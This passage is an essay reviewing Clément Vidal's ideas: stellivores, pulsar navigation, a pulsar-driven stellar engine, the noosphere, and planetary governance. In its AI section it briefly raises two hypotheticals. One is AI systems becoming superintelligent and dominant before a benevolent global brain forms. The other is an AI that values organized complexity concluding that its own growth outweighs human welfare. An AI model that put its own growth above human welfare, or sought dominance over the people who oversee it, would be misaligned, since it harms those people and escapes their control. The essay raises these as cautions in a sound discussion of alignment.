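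Twenty of the 130 white dwarfs are "nova-likes", which accrete continuously. Vidal and Kadian therefore treat them as controls, but still include them in the average. When the two groups are averaged separately, the published values give a power density of about 0.52 watts per kilogram for the nova-likes and about 0.076 for the other 110. The systems that are supposed not to be alive therefore have an average power density nearly seven times that of the systems that might be. Power density evidently depends on how fast a star accretes, and does not help identify stellivores.

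Vidal and Kadian accept that a high score is necessary for life but not sufficient. Even its necessity is doubtful, because the score depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. The Earth as a whole scores about 7,000 times lower than the Sun, since nearly all of its mass is lifeless rock, so a search for life based on high power density would miss it.

### Candles and geysers

A candle has a power density of about 100 watts per kilogram, fifty times that of a human body, and nobody thinks it is alive. Vidal and Kadian reply that a candle is an artificial object that cannot switch itself on or off, and soon burns down and reaches equilibrium with its surroundings. An organism works to stay away from equilibrium. This distinction is fair, but it means that the case for living double stars depends on showing control rather than high power density. In *Life at a stellar scale*, a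 2025 seminar for the European Astrobiology Institute, Vidal likewise asked whether accreting binaries are living or simply dissipative structures, which keep their form only while energy flows through them.

The geyser is a better counterexample because it regulates itself. Water heats underground until steam pressure drives it out, fresh water collects, and the cycle repeats. Old Faithful in Yellowstone erupts regularly this way. Vidal and Kadian answer that a geyser does not transform energy, that binaries erupt less predictably, and that a living system should have many feedback cycles instead of one. The first point is doubtful, since a geyser turns heat into motion, and irregular eruptions are not evidence of life. The third point could be tested if someone specified a pattern of control that gas, gravity and magnetism would not produce on their own.

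Vidal and Kadian propose some candidates for such control. On most neutron stars that produce bursts of nuclear burning, the bursts become rarer as accretion speeds up, even though fuel arrives faster. Some bursts follow one another within minutes, too soon for enough new fuel to arrive. Vidal and Kadian suggest that these stars may keep fuel in reserve, as animals store fat. Astrophysicists have suggested that some fuel survives the first burst, and that some burns slowly between bursts. In a few systems, a weak burst comes seconds before a normal one, which Vidal and Kadian compare to anticipation. They also suggest that a white dwarf could turn accretion on and off by tilting its magnetic field.

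Vidal and Kadian then go through the twenty functions that James Grier Miller, Smart's teacher, thought every living system must perform, and find behaviour consistent with up to ten. Several of these are easy to meet, since a volcano also takes in material, stores it and throws it out. Nearly all the functions that involve information, such as memory, decision and the decoding of signals, are missing, and these would best distinguish a civilization from a volcano.

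Vidal and Kadian caution that even 200 unexplained anomalies would not prove that aliens exist. They want biological models whose predictions can compete with those of physical models. Vidal made some predictions in the thesis, but they do little to distinguish biological from physical explanations. One is that astronomers will find a black hole below about three solar masses, which is lighter than a collapsing star should leave behind. A merger of two neutron stars might also make one. Another is that accreting binaries will be rarer in very distant galaxies, which we see as they were when young. We might expect this even if no binaries are alive, because dead stars take time to form.

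### A navigation system made of pulsars

Timing is the only information function that Vidal and Kadian attribute to binaries. A pulsar is a spinning neutron star whose beam sweeps past us. Millisecond pulsars turn once every 1.4 to 30 milliseconds, with a stability comparable to that of atomic clocks. About 80 per cent of them have a companion star, compared with 1 per cent of normal pulsars. In the standard account, gas accreted from the companion spun them up.

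A spacecraft could find its position by comparing the arrival times of pulses from several such pulsars, much as a phone uses signals from GPS satellites. Engineers in several countries are working on this, and in 2016 China launched a small satellite to test it. Light travels about 30 metres in 100 billionths of a second, so a timing error of that size corresponds to an error of about 30 metres in distance. Recent methods might achieve an accuracy of about 100 metres in practice. In *Pulsar Positioning System*, published in the *International Journal of Astrobiology* in 2019, Vidal (2017) asks whether somebody set this system up.

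Vidal proposes looking for features that a navigation system would need but that natural processes would not be expected to produce. Researchers could check how millisecond pulsars are spread through the galaxy, how their power varies, and whether their histories fit the standard account. They could also look for synchronised pulsars, for coordinates or other information in the pulses, and for signs that the system would still work for a traveller near the speed of light. Synchronisation or a readable message would be strong evidence, while the pulsars' distribution is much weaker evidence. Millisecond pulsars are spread more evenly over the sky than normal ones, which suits navigation, but he notes that this may partly reflect which pulsars are easiest to detect.

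Centauri Dreams' *Pulsar Navigation* (2018) stresses that Vidal does not present millisecond pulsars as evidence of engineering. Their usefulness for navigation would not show that they were engineered, since sailors steered for centuries by stars that were not put there for that purpose. Vidal more modestly proposes that even if pulsars are natural, they might serve as a common standard for time and position, because any civilization in the galaxy could use them.

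### The spider stellar engine

A stellivore would eventually run out of food and need another star. In 2024 Vidal published a design for the journey in the *Journal of the British Interplanetary Society*. He based it on spider pulsars, millisecond pulsars that are evaporating a small companion with their radiation and wind. Astronomers call them black widows if the companion has less than a tenth of the Sun's mass, and redbacks if it has more. Vidal suggests that the pulsar is using what is left of its companion as rocket fuel.

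The pulsar would propel the pair by heating its companion so that gas streams away in the opposite direction. The gas must leave at more than about 750 kilometres per second to escape the pair's gravity; otherwise it would not affect the pair's motion. If the companion evaporated steadily, the pushes from different parts of the orbit would cancel out, so the pulsar would have to heat it in short pulses, once per orbit and always at the same point. To turn within the plane of the orbit, the pulsar would heat the companion at a different point. To leave that plane, it would tilt the orbit by heating the companion unevenly. To slow down, it would send the gas forwards, perhaps with the help of a magnetic sail that drags against the thin gas between the stars.

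In Vidal's basic model, the system gains only 1.13 kilometres per second after 10.7 million years of thrust. If the gas left at three quarters of the speed of light, the gain would be 337 kilometres per second. Vidal also calculates the gain for a real system, PSR J1959+2048, the first black widow discovered. Using measured values for the outflow and evaporation, he gets about 0.001 kilometres per second over the same period. He says that the measurements are uncertain, and that a longer burn, faster gas or quicker evaporation would raise the figure.

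Vidal's boldest prediction concerns the same pulsar. He and three collaborators projected its path forwards and found that it may pass close to a star in about 420 years, though the distances are uncertain. If that star is its destination, the pulsar should slow down until their motions match. This would take a much stronger force than the thrust described above, which would change the pulsar's speed by less than a tenth of a millimetre per second in 420 years. Measurements of its motion from 1994 and 2022 agree within their errors. A precise new measurement in a few years could show whether it is slowing, which makes this one of the better tests of the hypothesis.

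Other comparisons leave more room for interpretation. The candidate redback PSR J2043+1711 is accelerating, and the astronomers who measured this concluded that another star had recently passed close to it. Vidal suggests that the pulsar arranged the encounter, either to gain speed or to capture a new companion. The black widow PSR J1311−3430 flares in X-rays every two hours and completes an orbit every hour and a half, so the flares fall at three evenly spaced points of the orbit. Vidal thinks this timing might be a way of keeping the system steady. He proposed both interpretations after the observations were made, without saying what would count against them.

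### Growth beyond starlight

The hypothesis also assumes that civilizations keep using more energy. In *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis (2025) find this assumption less secure than Kardashev supposed. They compared ten detailed scenarios for the Earth a thousand years from now. Civilization uses more energy than Type I in only one of them, and less than we do today in two. They also cite a calculation that 1 per cent annual growth in energy use would make the Earth uninhabitable in about a thousand years, whatever the source of the energy, because all energy use ends as heat.

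They reinterpret Kardashev's scale as a "luminosity limit", the most starlight that a civilization could collect within a region of a given size. All ten scenarios fall below it. A stellivore could exceed it by consuming matter, and they sketch two ways this could happen. An "early" stellivore would sacrifice its biosphere by turning its own planet into fuel, then consume its star and look for another. A "late" one would first spread through the galaxy on starlight and start consuming matter only once it had copies of itself elsewhere.

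Haqq-Misra and colleagues overstate the energy use of stellivores by a factor of a thousand. They give an average accreting neutron star an annual energy use of 2.8 × 10⁴⁰ joules, but the averages in Vidal and Kadian's paper imply 2.8 × 10³⁷. The white-dwarf and black-hole figures are too large by the same factor, which suggests a confusion of grams with kilograms. After the correction, stellivores that stay with one star still exceed the luminosity limit, but the travelling neutron stars and black holes, which Haqq-Misra and colleagues place above it, fall below it.

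### Responses

Vidal has tried to interest other researchers in these questions, including through a High Energy Astrobiology prize, but independent astronomers have published few responses. The astrophysicist Paul Sutter described the engine in Live Science's *The fastest-moving stars in the galaxy may be piloted by intelligent aliens*. He attributed to Vidal the view that alien engineering is an unlikely cause of the pulsars' behaviour, but that they are worth a look. Vidal himself was more hopeful, calling the candidates "promising starting points".

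Vidal and colleagues devote one paragraph to stellivores in their 2026 review of technosignatures. They say that standard models already explain many observations of these binaries, and that researchers still have to develop tests to distinguish the stellivore hypothesis from those models. Vidal led the review, so it is not an independent assessment, but he wrote it with 18 co-authors and warned readers that they would disagree about the merits of its proposals.

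## The global brain, artificial intelligence and planetary governance

In *Distributing Cognition* (2015), Vidal argues that people are creating the global brain by moving the functions of their own brains into machines. The chapter appeared in a book on the technological singularity, the hypothetical point at which machines become vastly more intelligent than humans. Vidal expects an energy shortage to hold the global brain back before any singularity arrives, and suggests that global brains elsewhere in the universe may have solved this problem, perhaps by becoming stellivores.

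### From local brains to a global brain

The mechanism is externalisation, the transfer of a function from brains to an outside medium that can often perform it faster and for many more people. Vidal applies the idea to memory, computation, hearing, vision, reasoning, navigation, and even emotions and actions. The chapter includes a short story about a day in 2060, when people live with the results.

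To navigate, a traveller at first has to remember the way. A paper map holds more routes than anyone could memorise, and printers can make thousands of copies. A phone with satellite positioning locates the traveller and picks a route in about a second. When thousands of phones report their speeds to one service, it can detect a traffic jam and send other drivers around it. The drivers then influence one another's routes without knowing it, through information that none of them has in their head.

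In organism.earth's *What is Extended Mind?*, the philosopher David Chalmers calls it uncontroversial that phones have taken over work our brains used to do, such as remembering phone numbers and maps. Vidal's argument also requires that all these people and devices add up to one intelligence. The traffic service gives him some support, since it solves a problem that no driver could solve alone. But its engineers gave it a single, narrow goal, while the people on a planetary network want many incompatible things, and connecting them does not remove those conflicts.

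### The planet as an organism

Vidal often uses the older word "noosphere" for much the same thing. It came out of discussions in Paris in the 1920s between the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, the mathematician Édouard Le Roy and the geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky. Teilhard first used it in an unpublished essay of May 1923, and Le Roy was the first to publish it, in 1928. They meant a layer of thought growing out of the biosphere, the layer of living things. The biologist Julian Huxley later complained that Teilhard had not made clear whether he meant human beings and their activities or the systems of thought in which they live.

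In *What is the Noosphere?* (Vidal 2021), an essay published in a journal in 2024, Vidal tries to settle the meaning of "noosphere" using Miller's living systems theory, which he also applies to double stars. Of Miller's twenty subsystems, eight process matter and energy, ten process information, and two do both. Vidal says "noosphere" can mean a planetary superorganism with all twenty, or only the ten that process information. The second meaning is close to the global brain.

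The table gives some examples. Those in the last column are Miller's, from 1978, except for the timer, which is Vidal's.

| Subsystem | Function | In the body | Above the level of nations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributor | Carries materials to each part | Blood circulation | UNICEF, delivering food to children |
| Timer | Coordinates processes in time | Biological clock | Atomic time and satellite navigation |
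| Memory | Stores information | Neural memory | United Nations library |
| Decider | Controls the whole system | Higher brain functions | Council of Ministers of the European Communities |
| Output transducer | Sends information out | Speech and writing | Spokesman of the Warsaw Treaty Organization |

A spokesman for one side in the Cold War did not represent the whole planet, and Vidal notes that Miller had something narrower than the noosphere in mind. A match for each subsystem is also rather easy to find. Vidal credits Teilhard with identifying 14 of them in a 1947 essay, but he uses three of the passages he cites as evidence for two subsystems each. His evidence for the decider is Teilhard's remark that mankind will wake up to a "panorganized" world, but Teilhard does not say there who will decide anything.

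The list is more useful for asking what the planet lacks. Vidal thinks the planet's timer is complete, and wonders whether having three satellite navigation systems is wasteful or a sensible precaution. The planet has no equivalent of a warm-blooded animal's temperature control, since we have not stabilised the climate. It also has almost no decider, because nobody governs the planet as a whole. Vidal would prioritise survival functions such as temperature control over more advanced ones such as a planetary consciousness.

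Vidal draws the organism's boundary around the whole planet, which makes fossil fuels a limited reserve inside it. If the organism consisted only of humanity, coal and oil would be food from outside, and the atmosphere would be a place to put waste. People who already care about the rest of the planet will prefer Vidal's boundary, but living systems theory does not require it.

Vidal acknowledges that comparisons between societies and bodies have a bad history. The Roman consul Menenius Agrippa used one to argue that the hands should not rebel against the other organs, and totalitarian regimes have used talk of health and parasites to justify atrocities. Among recent authors, Robert Aunger wrote that superorganism theory suggests it is legitimate to injure or kill outsiders, and Gregory Stock raised the possibility that someone would release a contagious infection to reduce human fertility.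 Vidal is shocked by both and blames hasty use of the analogy. Haste seems to be only part of the problem, because nobody objects when a body sacrifices some of its cells, but people have interests that matter whether or not they serve the whole.

### A transition without competitors

Vidal regards the noosphere above all as a major evolutionary transition, one of the few radical changes in the history of life. Others include the origin of life, multicellular organisms and the cultural transmission of knowledge. In several of these transitions, independent units became parts of a larger one. The main obstacle was free-riding, which Vidal, following the evolutionary theorist John Stewart, calls the cooperation barrier. For example, a cell that multiplies at its neighbours' expense may do well for a time while it damages the body, so bodies need ways to suppress such cells. On the planetary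 scale, the units that must cooperate are nation states and other international actors.

Natural selection helped earlier groups overcome the barrier, because groups that controlled their cheats tended to outlast groups that did not. The Earth's noosphere has no rivals to compete with. Vidal raises this difficulty himself and offers two ways around it. Researchers could simulate alternative futures and let those compete, or nations could trade laws, tax systems and other parts of government in what Stewart calls a "vertical market". Either might help people find better institutions. However, natural selection worked without anyone's agreement, whereas a simulation can remove a bad policy only if a government acts on the result.

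He also proposes extending the Gaia hypothesis, which describes how life and the Earth's surface regulate each other. In his version, "Anthropogaïa", humans deliberately help regulate both. He calls the task almost godlike but not impossible.

### Teilhard's critics

Vidal takes much of this picture from Teilhard, whom many scientists distrust. The biologist Peter Medawar, reviewing Teilhard's book *The Phenomenon of Man*, called most of it "nonsense, tricked out with a variety of metaphysical conceits". He objected that Teilhard used words such as "energy" as metaphors while claiming to write science, and he found no evidence that evolution has a main direction. Teilhard held that animal lineages evolve towards larger brains, but Medawar pointed out that some do not.

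In *Pierre Teilhard de Chardin*, Vidal (2021) concedes that Teilhard mixed biology with metaphysics, theology and mysticism, and that this did not always meet scientific standards. He doubts that Teilhard's "law of complexity-consciousness", which holds that complexity and consciousness grow together, is robust enough to be a law. He suggests restating the part about complexity in terms of Bennett's logical depth, which does not measure consciousness.

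Vidal also rejects Teilhard's idea that a future state, the "Omega Point", pulls evolution towards itself, but he still thinks evolution has a direction. He argues that larger and better-managed human groups outcompeted smaller ones without any noosphere drawing them on. He compares evolution to rain on a mountain, where nobody can predict the path of each drop but we know the water will run downhill.

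We know this because we understand gravity. Vidal admits that evolution has no single equivalent of gravity, and suggests that selection, cooperation and the capacity to evolve may together raise average fitness. But fitter organisms are not always more complex. Tapeworms, for example, descend from animals that had a gut, and do well without one. Vidal has a good reply to the charge of mysticism, but Medawar's doubt about whether evolution has a main direction remains.

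His paper does not discuss a more recent criticism by Slattery (2024), who examines racist and eugenic ideas in Teilhard's writings from 1905 onwards in *The Extent and Impact of Racism and Eugenics*. These ideas also matter for the noosphere, because anyone who describes humanity as one organism moving in one direction may be tempted to rank some people as further along.

### The Third Story

Vidal has promoted the noosphere outside universities through Human Energy. According to P2P Foundation's *Clément Vidal on the Noosphere as the Current Evolutionary Stage*, he wrote an introduction to the subject for Human Energy's website, based on Teilhard's 1947 essay. Human Energy also funded a working paper by Vidal, Heylighen and their colleague Shima Beigi.

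*The Third Story of the Universe* (Heylighen, Beigi and Vidal, 2024) describes three kinds of worldview. The First Story is religious and gives people values, but its account of the world is no longer credible if taken literally. The Second is the clockwork universe of classical physics, which allows accurate predictions but provides no purpose. In the Third, the universe organises itself into ever more complex and conscious systems, and people find meaning by taking part in this process.

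The paper relies on Aaron Antonovsky's concept of a "sense of coherence", the feeling that life is comprehensible, manageable and meaningful. Heylighen and colleagues think many people have lost this feeling. They cite a study in which a sense of coherence clearly protected against anxiety, depression and post-traumatic stress, while religiosity had no meaningful correlation with any of them. They hope the Third Story will restore this sense, but do not test whether hearing it does so.

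The values they recommend are fitness, consciousness and synergy, meaning that things do better together than apart. Their first example is the atom, where a neutron that would soon decay on its own can last indefinitely when bound to protons in the nucleus. They argue that selection tends to replace conflict with cooperation because conflict wastes resources. They accept that facts do not imply values but, like Vidal's thesis, they move from one to the other when they say that we should avoid unfit arrangements because these will not last. This reasoning does not rule out cruel institutions, which can also be durable.

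They also use the Covid pandemic to illustrate the resilience of the noosphere. They acknowledge that it killed millions of people, yet write that it "passed without major disasters" because it caused no famine, economic collapse or persistent recession. This may be a fair description of how the world's supply chains held up, but it is a very odd description of the pandemic. It shows how easily someone thinking about the health of a superorganism can overlook the people in it.

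### Parents of artificial intelligence

In February 2023, just over two months after ChatGPT's release, Vidal told Houle that AI was "finally delivering". He credited larger datasets, faster chips and deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. He advised friends to ask ChatGPT a very difficult question in a field they knew well, and said that the answer was correct and insightful every time. This overstated its reliability, since ChatGPT often invented facts at the time. His expectation of an "amazing explosion" of AI between then and 2040–2100 was better supported. By December 2026, AI systems often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

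Vidal thought a machine could be intelligent without working like a human mind. A pocket calculator is better than any human at basic arithmetic, and ChatGPT's intelligence was real at least in a practical sense because its answers were useful. AI had started by imitating human thought, he said, but had since diverged from it significantly.

Houle suggested that the word "artificial" made people distrust AI. Vidal replied that we should see the creation of AI as "an act of generosity", in which humans offer their cognitive abilities to other media that can amplify them and spread them around the world. He added that we should try to be the parents of AI rather than oppose it. He asked what being a good parent to an AI would mean, but did not answer.

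Human parents can expect a child to have roughly the same kinds of feelings and needs as other people. Vidal explains that AI does not process information as humans do, so its makers cannot make the same assumption. Even if they act out of generosity, their motive does not determine how the AI will behave.

Vidal was more cautious about the planet's nervous system. He wanted both humans and AI involved in running it, so AI might help to supply the missing decider. But he said that handing all our decisions to AI "may not be the smartest choice", at least in the short term.

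There is also a risk that artificial intelligence would take over governance anyway. In *Dialogue 11.1* (2015), published in the same book as *Distributing Cognition*, a commentator found a benevolent global brain plausible but saw no strong argument that it was more likely than a disaster in which individual AI systems become superintelligent and dominant first. Externalisation does not rule this out, because the functions that leave human brains could collect in a few machines controlled by one company, or by nobody, instead of spreading across a network.

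Vidal and Smart discussed the ethics of AI in "Ethical Foundations for Artificial and Extraterrestrial Intelligence", a 2024 chapter in a book about value beyond Earth. Treating the two kinds of intelligence together fits Vidal's earlier search for values that hold always and everywhere, since such values would apply to any intelligence, whatever its origin. A universal ethics could help with one part of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, by suggesting which values to aim for. Engineers would still need to know how to instil those values, check that a system has them, and correct it if it does not. The chosen values could also be harmful. An AI that gave organized complexity the highest value, as Vidal and Delahaye's ethics might suggest, could conclude that its own growth mattered more than human welfare.

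### The planetary cooperation barrier

Vidal returned to the missing decider in "The Planetary Cooperation Barrier", the subject of his October 2026 seminar at CLEA. According to the abstract in CLEA's *All events (since 2021)*, a deadlock across geological, biological, cultural and institutional domains prevents the Earth's spheres from forming a viable, cooperative system. To diagnose this deadlock, Vidal uses the theory of major transitions, the cybernetician Stafford Beer's model of what an organisation needs to survive, and evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when their success depends on what others do.

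A simple game shows how such a deadlock can arise. Suppose that ten countries can each cut pollution at a cost of 10, and that each cut brings a benefit of 3 to every country, including the one that made it. If all ten cut, each gains 30 and pays 10, for a net gain of 20. But a country that refuses while the other nine cut gains 27 and pays nothing. Whatever the others do, a country is 7 better off refusing, so all of them refuse and nobody gains. A penalty of more than 7 for refusing would make it worthwhile for every country to cut.

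Vidal wants to change the payoffs in this way for every actor, including the most powerful and selfish. In passages of the paper reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Planetary Governance as a Design Problem*, he sets out three tasks:

- Suppress free-riding, by making theft, cheating, war, environmental damage and the manipulation of information costly.
- Reward cooperation, for example on climate protection, care of the environment and stable peace.
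- Govern the geosphere, biosphere and noosphere as one system, with rights and responsibilities in all three.

He also calls for a planetary constitution, partly because successful groups need a shared identity and purpose. States would keep as much sovereignty as possible, giving way only on planetary issues, but sovereignty would carry responsibilities as well as privileges. States would also consent to penalties that bind themselves, an arrangement the ecologist Garrett Hardin called "mutual coercion mutually agreed upon". A new governing body would handle global policy as a third field beside domestic and foreign policy. Vidal knows that earlier efforts failed, and finds it sobering that two world wars did not produce a world constitution.

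The plan partly conflicts with some of his other recent work. In the Third Story paper, he and his co-authors admire how goods and information circulate without a central controller, and expect the world's problems to be "resolved increasingly quickly and efficiently". In the 2024 version of his noosphere essay, excerpted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Clément Vidal’s*, he doubts that traditional centralized planning can develop the superorganism. Combining common rules with decentralized action might reconcile these positions, but somebody would still have to enforce the rules.

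The proposal is weakest on enforcement. In the game above, a penalty solves the problem once it is in place, but the countries that profit from refusing the cuts must first agree to it, and they have the same reason to refuse the penalty. Vidal calls planetary governance a solvable design problem, but this leaves open why a powerful state would adopt even a good design.

He looks for precedents in the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. Redford and Bastida (2024) report that 197 countries have ratified the protocol and that nearly 99 per cent of ozone-depleting substances have been phased out. The protocol changed the payoffs much as Vidal recommends, by restricting trade in these substances with countries outside the treaty and providing a fund to help poorer members comply. Its task was easier than replacing fossil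 fuels, however, because relatively few companies made the chemicals and they could develop substitutes.

The IMF limits sovereignty because it can demand policy changes in return for lending to governments in financial trouble, but its leverage is greatest over countries that need to borrow. The United States rarely has to worry about the IMF's conditions, and has enough votes to block the fund's most important decisions by itself. The IMF is therefore a poor model for restraining the most powerful states, which Vidal's design would have to do.
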